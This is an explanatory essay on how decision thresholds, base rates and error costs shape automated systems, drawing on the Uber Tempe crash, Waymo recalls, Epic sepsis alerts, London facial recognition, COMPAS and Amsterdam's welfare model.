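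This reply doesn't fully answer people who think that rights should not be traded against savings. Suppose the cost of a missed fraud case doubled from 10 units to 20. The rule would lower the threshold for an accusation from 84% to 72%, although nothing about the accused or the harm to them had changed. Someone who believes that the state owes people good evidence before it accuses them would keep the threshold where it was. A ratio calculated from their threshold would match their choice, but it wouldn't be their reason for it.

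However, a belief in rights does not by itself determine the threshold. Any threshold below 100% will lead to some false accusations, and with uncertain evidence a threshold of 100% would mean accusing nobody. Criminal courts face the same problem. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so even under his principle courts would convict some innocent people.

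Rights can more easily limit what an organisation may do based on a score. For example, the law could forbid the agency to stop anyone's benefits because of a score but let it ask for a payslip. If that request does an honest claimant 1 unit of harm instead of 50, the threshold for making it is 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%, and the agency could write to everyone who scores 40 or more without yet accusing anyone. This seems the best way to combine the two views. The limits apply however much money the agency would save by ignoring them, and the agency uses the formula only for choices within those limits.

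Another way to avoid setting a single price is to count the two kinds of harm separately. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) treat a lender's losses and the burden on applicants as separate objectives. They look for policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other, so that the people involved can choose among them. In the agency's table, a threshold of 20 is worse than 40 for both the agency and the accused, so everyone can rule it out without agreeing on a price. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 costs the agency 290 units and spares 110 honest people. Officials and the public may find it easier to argue about that exchange than about what an accusation is worth.

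The list of options may change once a policy is in force. A loan can pay for training that raises the borrower's income, or become a debt the borrower cannot repay. Valdrighi and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain conditions, a lender that gives more weight to the burden on disadvantaged applicants can end up better off, because the people it accepts become better customers. A lender that measured costs on old records would not see this effect.

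The costs are often unknown, but the agency may not need to know them exactly. In the invented example, accusing only people who score 80 or more has the lowest total cost whenever a false accusation costs the accused between 14 and 69 units. Two officials who estimated that cost at 20 and 60 would therefore choose the same threshold. If they estimated it at 5 and 50, they would choose different thresholds, but they would at least know that this figure was worth investigating.

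The costs of errors can also differ from case to case, and the threshold can change with them. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves, and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Because correct decisions now earn money, the cost of an error is its loss plus the gain the correct decision would have brought. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is at least about 40%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability is at least about 4%.

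Applying this method to people is harder to defend. A false accusation does less damage to someone with savings than to someone who needs next week's benefit to pay the rent. If the agency tailored the threshold to each person, it could accuse the first person on weaker evidence, and it would have to look into everyone's finances. The agency could instead use one threshold for everyone, based on the harm to the people a false accusation would hurt most. That would protect them without treating anyone else's innocence as less important, though the agency would miss more fraud.

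### Automated driving

When a welfare agency is unsure about a claim, it can leave the claim alone without putting anyone in physical danger. A self-driving car at speed may have no safe option. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, and if it brakes hard for a shadow, the vehicle behind may hit it.

The right threshold depends on the traffic. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking hard for nothing on an empty road. The car should then brake if the probability that a pedestrian is in its path is at least 1/101, or about 1%. If a lorry following closely makes needless braking ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%. (These ratios are invented too.) Waiting usually gives the car clearer evidence, but at 44 mph it travels about 65 feet every second.

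Uber's attempt to reduce false alarms was part of what led to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat, struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed what the software did. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

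The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called "action suppression", because it feared the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make violent manoeuvres to avoid them. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it started. When the delay ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

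The delay worked like a higher threshold, because the evidence of danger had to last for a second before the car would brake. The car would probably have hit her even without the delay, because by the time the software recognised the emergency, stopping in time required harder braking than its limit allowed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had reached that limit at once. But Uber also restricted how quickly braking could build up, and with that restriction the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph. The delay mattered less than the software's failure to work out where she was going in the four seconds before it recognised the emergency.

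The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development will produce false alarms, but it criticised Uber for removing other protection at the same time. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference, and relied on the operator to catch what its software missed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks, Arizona's weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

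After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and changed the software to keep track of an object's path even when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the new software missed fewer hazards without raising more false alarms, which changing the delay alone could not have achieved. But by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the top speed before the crash.

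Tesla drivers have reported the opposite error, often called "phantom braking". In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating sudden braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints, with no crashes or injuries reported at that point. Drivers said their cars slowed sharply at higher speeds, with the driver-assistance system on, when nothing in the lane ahead required it.

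NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found that the braking did not close the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a collision, but it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

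These figures suggest that false alarms became rarer and did less harm than drivers had feared. But some owners of ageing cars may have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. The figures also leave out the opposite error, failing to brake when needed. If Tesla had reduced needless braking just by making the cars slower to react, complaints would have fallen in the same way, and the harm would have appeared in crash reports instead.

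The most recent American recalls of driverless cars mostly concern misses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists among the state's reasons three cars that drove into construction zones near Burlingame and another that tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its safety approach and said the closed-lane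 problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

Waymo could make its cars stop whenever they might be facing a closure or a police signal, but a car that stopped for every traffic cone or raised arm would block roads and could cause crashes. A badly chosen threshold is also not the only possible explanation. If the software has never learned what a particular closure looks like, it may score the closure too low for any practical threshold to catch. Waymo had already recalled its cars once for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

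An earlier Waymo fix is also in doubt. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo said the new software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, since a fleet that drives more miles meets more school buses. NHTSA would need to compare the share of stopped buses that the cars failed to stop for before and after the change.

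## Why most alarms about rare events can be false

When an event is rare, even a fairly accurate system can raise several false alarms for every true one. A count of false alarms means little without the total number of cases, and the same is true of a count of the school buses that robotaxis fail to stop for.

### Bayes' rule and the sepsis alarm

Researchers at Tufts Medical Center tested the second Epic Sepsis Model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. Doctors never saw the model's scores, so they could not react to them. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

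Of 1,000 such stays, about 33 involve sepsis. The model flags 62% of these, or about 20, and misses 13. It also wrongly flags 12.4% of the other 967, which is about 120 false alarms. Only 20 of the 140 flagged stays involve sepsis, so there are about six false alarms for every true one.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The system correctly flags a share s × b of all cases and wrongly flags a share (1 − c) × (1 − b). PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

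**PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).**

With the Tufts figures, this is 0.0205 / (0.0205 + 0.1199), or about 14.6%. The researchers reported 14.5%, and the difference comes from rounding.

If sepsis were ten times rarer, at 0.33% of stays, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 10,000 stays would include 33 patients with sepsis. The model would still catch 20 of them and miss 13, but it would raise about 1,236 false alarms. PPV would fall to 1.6%, or about 60 false alarms for every true one.

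The same calculation is simpler with odds. At Tufts there was one stay with sepsis for about every 29 without. An alert was five times as likely in a stay with sepsis (62%) as in one without (12.4%), so it raised the odds of sepsis from 1:29 to 5:29. If sepsis were a tenth as common, the odds would start at 1:302, and the same alert would raise them only to 5:302.

Sensitivity and specificity vary in real hospitals. For example, sepsis was much rarer among Tufts patients under 34, but alerts about them were more often correct because the model wrongly flagged so few of them. Predicting PPV therefore requires sensitivity and specificity as well as the base rate.

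Even if the model caught all 33 patients with sepsis, PPV would rise only to about 22% if it still raised 120 false alarms. For half the alarms to be true at the current sensitivity, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of patients without sepsis, instead of 12.4%.

A low base rate can also make a system look better than it is. Of the Tufts patients whom the model did not flag, 98.5% did not have sepsis, but that is only slightly higher than the 96.7% of all patients who did not have it. A program that never raised an alarm would have missed every case of sepsis and still been right about 96.7% of stays, compared with about 87% for the model.

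A PPV of 14.5% can be high enough to act on. A flagged patient was more than four times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. By the cost rule, responding to every alert is worthwhile if missing a case is at least six times as bad as responding needlessly. That is easy to believe if the response is a nurse's quick check, but harder if it is a course of strong antibiotics.

### Alarm counts at four health systems

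In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, 7,401 of the 227,091 visits involved sepsis. The researchers collected scores starting when each health system switched on the second model. That model triggered the alerts while the first one kept scoring the same patients in the background, so the researchers could compare the two directly. The figures below are for the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

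| Health system | Base rate | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

These base rates leave out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give them a reliable score.

The model wrongly flagged three times as large a share of patients without sepsis in Oregon as at MetroHealth, which had the best specificity. Oregon still had a higher PPV because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth, with the model's sensitivity and specificity there unchanged, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true. A hospital that judged the software by PPV alone would wrongly conclude that it worked better in Oregon.

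At the same sensitivity, the first model raised between 6 and 13 false alarms for every true one (a PPV between 7% and 14%), while the second raised between 3 and 7. Wong and colleagues found that the second model did better at all four health systems and at every threshold.

Its figures may be slightly too good because staff could see its alerts. If a doctor responded to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had a large effect, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch and the hospitals had already been responding to alerts from the first model.

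The first model became notorious in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, the model scored 63% on the pairwise measure of ranking, much worse than Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the findings. These results do not apply to the second model. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

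### One patient, many predictions

The Tufts figure of 14.5% counts each hospital stay once. But the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and each score is another chance for a false alarm.

When the Tufts researchers counted by stay, they used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. If the model flagged a patient on Monday and sepsis began on Thursday, Monday's alert was not counted. When they counted by prediction, they checked each patient every hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and recording whether sepsis began in the next eight. Monday's alert is then a false alarm, and if the score stays high, so is every hourly check until eight hours before the sepsis. PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

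Much of this fall follows from Bayes' rule. The base rate is now the share of hourly checks followed by sepsis within eight hours, rather than the share of stays that involve sepsis. A patient who develops sepsis after four days in hospital has had more than 90 hourly checks, and only about the last eight count as real cases.

The model also ranked patients less accurately in this count, scoring 62% on the pairwise measure instead of 86%. The researchers consider 86% too generous. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm, while patients with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week.

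Ranking fell less steeply at other hospitals. In the four-system study, the score for predictions up to four hours ahead was between 75% and 86%. Those hospitals had adjusted the model to their own patients, while the Tufts researchers tested Epic's general version and expected that local adjustment would have improved it. But local adjustment did not solve the false alarm problem. When Wong and colleagues counted by prediction, PPV was 2% to 4% for sepsis within four hours and 3% to 5% within 12 hours.

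The right count for a hospital depends on what its staff do with an alert. If each alert sends a nurse to look for sepsis that is about to begin, the count by prediction measures the nurse's workload. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If an alert only puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, an alert on Monday is useful even if sepsis begins on Thursday. On that basis, staff would have to handle four to eight alerts for each correct one.

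### How muting can hide a true alarm

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours because staff may start to ignore alarms that sound too often. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low because it muted alerts based on when they occurred, whether or not they were correct.

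When the Tufts researchers simulated the same eight-hour rule, the model's score on the pairwise measure fell from 62% to 53%, barely better than guessing. They think this is probably because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier in their stay, and those alarms silence the ones that would have come just before the sepsis.

Suppose the model flags a patient at 6 a.m., and a nurse examines her and finds no sign of sepsis. The system then mutes further alerts about her until 2 p.m. At noon her score rises above the threshold again, this time because of a real infection, and sepsis begins at 2.30 p.m. Muting has cut the staff's warning from two and a half hours to half an hour.

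If the sepsis had begun at 1.30 p.m. instead, the 6 a.m. alert would have counted as correct under the study's eight-hour rule. But the nurse had already checked the patient and found nothing, and no second alert would have come before the sepsis.

Shorter muting would reduce this risk but bring back more repeat alerts. A hospital could also let a much higher score override the muting, so that a patient whose condition worsened rapidly would still trigger a new alert. Either way, testing the model alone cannot show how well it will warn staff, because the muting rule changes which warnings they see.

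### Ten false alerts from three million faces

People wanted by the police are much rarer on a London street than sepsis is in a hospital, but most police facial recognition alerts in London are correct. In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. The list includes people wanted by the police or courts and people under court-imposed conditions, such as some sex offenders. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

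Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces with live facial recognition. The software raised 2,077 alerts, and the police counted 10 of them as false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high.

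A passer-by who is not on the watchlist has about a 0.0003% chance of triggering a false alert. When an officer receives an alert, there is a 0.48% chance that it is wrong. As with the spam filter, either figure could be called the false alarm rate. The force chose the smaller one for its press release, but even the larger one is low.

Most alarms can be false when the false alarm rate is high compared with the base rate. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged 12.4% of patients without sepsis, and only 3.3% of all patients had it. The cameras raised about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces and one false alert for every 315,000, so correct alerts outnumbered false ones by about 200 to one. If they had wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, about 60% of their alerts would have been false, even with a specificity of 99.9%.

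The share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site.

The threshold probably explains part of the recent low rate. The force typically uses 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a lower threshold of 0.6, it wrongly matched about one person in 6,000, according to a police statement that Brian Sims quotes in Security Matters. At that rate, the force would have had more than 500 false alerts in the year instead of 10. Conditions on the street may also have differed from those in the test.

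The size of the watchlist also matters, because the software compares each face with everyone on it. In 2026 the lists mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 people, according to the log in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Each added name creates another chance of a false match with every passer-by, but it can produce a correct match only if the person named walks past. Adding people who never visit the area would therefore raise the false alarm rate without finding anyone.

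The log gives similar results for 2026. Between 6 January and 16 October, the cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and raised about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false. The police also list about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, the false alerts would make up only about 2% of the total.

Even at a low error rate, the number of errors can grow as a system scans more people. The force recorded more false alerts in those nine and a half months than in the whole of the earlier year, mainly because it scanned more faces. If it scanned three million faces a day instead of three million a year, the same rate would produce about ten false alerts a day.

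In the earlier year, officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were black.

Police in Western Australia also reported their errors as a share of faces scanned. In a five-month trial that ended in 2026, they scanned 1,380,882 faces and had nine false alerts, which they reported as a 0.00065% error rate. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes this calculation. The police credited the alerts with 122 arrests, encounters with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those were 278 separate correct alerts and there were no others, about 3% of the alerts were false. That would be several times the share in London, but the estimate is rough because the categories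 may overlap and some correct alerts may have led to none of these outcomes.

### One false alert at the railway stations

British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, began a six-month trial of live facial recognition at London stations on 11 February 2026. It used NeoFace M40, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that the National Physical Laboratory had tested for the two other forces (British Transport Police, 2026). By June the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

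The number of faces scanned later passed 500,000, but there was still only one alert (Rahouadj, 2026, *Reconnaissance faciale*). The trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

About 0.0002% of the faces scanned triggered a false alert, slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's rate of 0.0003%. But there was only one alert, and it was false, so 100% of alerts were wrong. A single alert is too little evidence to estimate how often future alerts would be wrong, but it shows that an officer can infer little about whether an alert is correct from the false alert rate per face scanned.

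More surprisingly, the trial produced no correct alerts. If the station cameras had raised correct alerts as often as the Metropolitan Police's cameras did, 500,000 faces would have produced about 330. That difference is too large to be due to chance. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras that more than 470,000 people walked past. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that those cameras also raised just one false alert but led to many arrests, including 37 for breaches of court-imposed conditions.

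Croydon and the stations therefore had almost the same false alarm rate but very different numbers of correct alerts. Few people on the railway watchlist may have passed the cameras. The list may have been shorter or less suited to the stations, or people on it may have seen the signs and taken the alternative route that British Transport Police provided for anyone who did not want to be scanned. Alternatively, people on the list may have walked past and the cameras missed them, perhaps because of the lighting, the camera angles or a higher threshold. The alert counts are consistent with either explanation.

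### The people the cameras did not flag

The same gap exists in the Metropolitan Police's figures. The force's log records alerts, arrests and the estimated number of faces at each location, but has no column for people on the watchlist who passed without an alert. The police usually cannot know about these people, because they relied on the software to find out who was there.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software correctly matched 89% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6, according to the police statement that Sims quotes. If it did as well on London's streets, the force's 2,067 correct alerts in the earlier year would imply about 255 misses. But under the same conditions, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.64 cannot be higher than at 0.6, and it may be lower. If the software caught only half of the people it was looking for, it missed 2,067 of them. The force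 would still have reported 2,077 alerts, 10 errors and the same rate of 0.0003%.

Only a test with people whose identities the police already know can measure misses directly. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes such a measure for another company's software, which is how often it correctly identifies people in the video who are on the watchlist. The report also describes a separate measure of how often the software wrongly identifies people who are not on the watchlist.

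Police can run a similar check where they use the cameras. The British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 2* (2026) provides for a "Blue Watchlist" to test system performance. Officers on such a list could walk through a station at busy times. If the cameras caught nearly all of them, the lack of correct alerts would suggest that few wanted people had passed, but if the cameras missed many, they had probably missed wanted people too.

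## Why errors fall more heavily on some groups and individuals

A system's overall error rates are averages that can hide large differences between groups of people. Tufts researchers tested the second Epic Sepsis Model using the same threshold of 25 for every patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also gives the results by age.

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
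|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7,647 | 7,808 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Share of stays without sepsis that the model flagged | 0.8% | 32% |
| Share of stays with sepsis that the model missed | 65% | 33% |
| PPV | 23% | 14% |

The model was about 40 times as likely to raise a false alarm for an older patient without sepsis as for a younger one, and about twice as likely to miss sepsis in a younger patient as in an older one. If doctors had seen the model's scores and acted on them, older patients would have received most of the needless tests and treatment, and the model would have given doctors no warning for most younger patients with sepsis.

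One threshold had these opposite effects because older patients tended to score higher whether or not they had sepsis. Other illnesses may partly explain this, since they can produce some of the same abnormal readings. A hospital could set a lower threshold for younger patients and a higher one for older patients, but it would then raise more false alarms among the young and miss more cases among the old. The model also ranked pairs of patients correctly less often among the over-69s (75%) than among the under-34s (87%), so older patients would generally face a worse trade-off between missed cases and false alarms at any threshold.

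### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that some differences in error rates between groups follow from arithmetic. Its identity links a group's base rate (p) and positive predictive value (PPV) to its false positive rate (FPR), which is 1 minus specificity, and its false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 minus sensitivity.

A group of N people contains pN real cases, and the system catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every real case it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. With a PPV of 25%, for example, there are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 false positives for each true one. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the thing sought gives the false positive rate:

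**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).**

For the over-69s at Tufts, this is (0.070 / 0.930) × (0.863 / 0.137) × 0.671, or about 32%, which matches the table.

Suppose two groups have different base rates, but the system has the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both. The second and third factors are then equal across the groups but the first differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a system that raises no false alarms, which is rare when the evidence is uncertain. Such a system has a PPV of 100%, so the second factor and the false positive rate are zero in both groups.

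The Tufts results by race come close to this situation. The researchers describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, and PPV was 14% for white patients and 16% for Black patients. The model missed 37% of sepsis cases among white patients and 40% among Black patients. But sepsis was twice as common among white patients, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of white patients without sepsis, compared with 6% of Black patients without it.

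### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova wrote her proof in response to an argument about COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with the defendants' arrests over the next two years, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

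| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded as reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the right test was PPV, the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffended. That share was about six in ten in each group, so a higher-risk score meant much the same for Black and white defendants.

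Both descriptions fit the same scores. Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and missed 40% of reoffenders in both groups. With the base rates in the table, it would still have wrongly labelled 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. More accurate predictions would shrink the gap. If PPV were 90% in both groups and the miss rate stayed at 40%, the false positive rates would be 7% and 4%.

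According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the positive predictive value but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Other critics thought a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the racial gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk.

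Differences in criminal history and age explain part of the gap. Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. She also calculated that if everyone with a higher-risk score spent 12 months in prison and everyone else went free, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones.

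### What the proof leaves open

Chouldechova's proof does not determine which rates should be equal. She calculated that if PPV stayed equal across groups, giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She therefore suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group.

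The objection to separate thresholds is that they would treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race. Setting thresholds by the harm that errors do also gives everyone the same threshold if an error harms each person equally. With one threshold and calibrated scores, however, a group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate. Innocent members of that group can reasonably object that they are more likely to be wrongly flagged because of what other members have done.

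What happens to people who are flagged seems the best guide to which error rate should carry more weight. If a high score leads to jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, because it measures how often the system flags people who would have done nothing wrong. If a high score leads to job training or treatment, the false negative rate matters more, because the people the system misses don't get that help.

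The proof also takes the base rates as given, and those rates may be wrong. COMPAS's developers and critics both relied on arrest records, which omit offenders who weren't caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police catch 300 in one and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rates are both 40%. If the software correctly predicts that someone will reoffend but police don't catch them, the prediction is counted as a false positive.

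Officials' decisions can distort records too. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. If caseworkers punished these people more for the same conduct, a model trained on the fines would learn to predict more fraud among them. Testing the model's PPV against the same records would not reveal the problem, because its predictions would match the fines.

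The system's decisions can also change base rates. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender's error costs may fall because its applicants have become worse off and less able to repay, which makes refusing them correct more often.

For these reasons, a gap in error rates is weak evidence of discrimination but a good reason to look further. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that a large gap should create a presumption that the organisation must disclose more about its system. The organisation could try to rebut this presumption. This first check would have few drawbacks, because an organisation can publish its error rates without revealing trade secrets or helping people to cheat.

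### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a model

Amsterdam had to choose between measures of fairness when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city knew the risks because the Netherlands had recently had a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Investigators could demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home unannounced.

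According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 44% of non-Dutch and 26% of Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation. But of the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch did not warrant investigation. As with COMPAS, the two measures suggested bias against different groups, the false positive rate against non-Dutch applicants and the positive predictive value against Dutch applicants.

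The city chose a different measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the original model wrongly flagged 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones. Even if two groups are equal on this measure, blameless people in them may not face the same risk. Suppose half of one group and a tenth of another warrant investigation, and the model wrongly flags 9% of each whole group. A blameless person then has an 18% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

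The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers reweighted the past cases used in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this almost closed the gap. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

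In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may have been chance, because the 1,600 applications included few false positives from each group. The live applicants may also have differed from the people in the training data.

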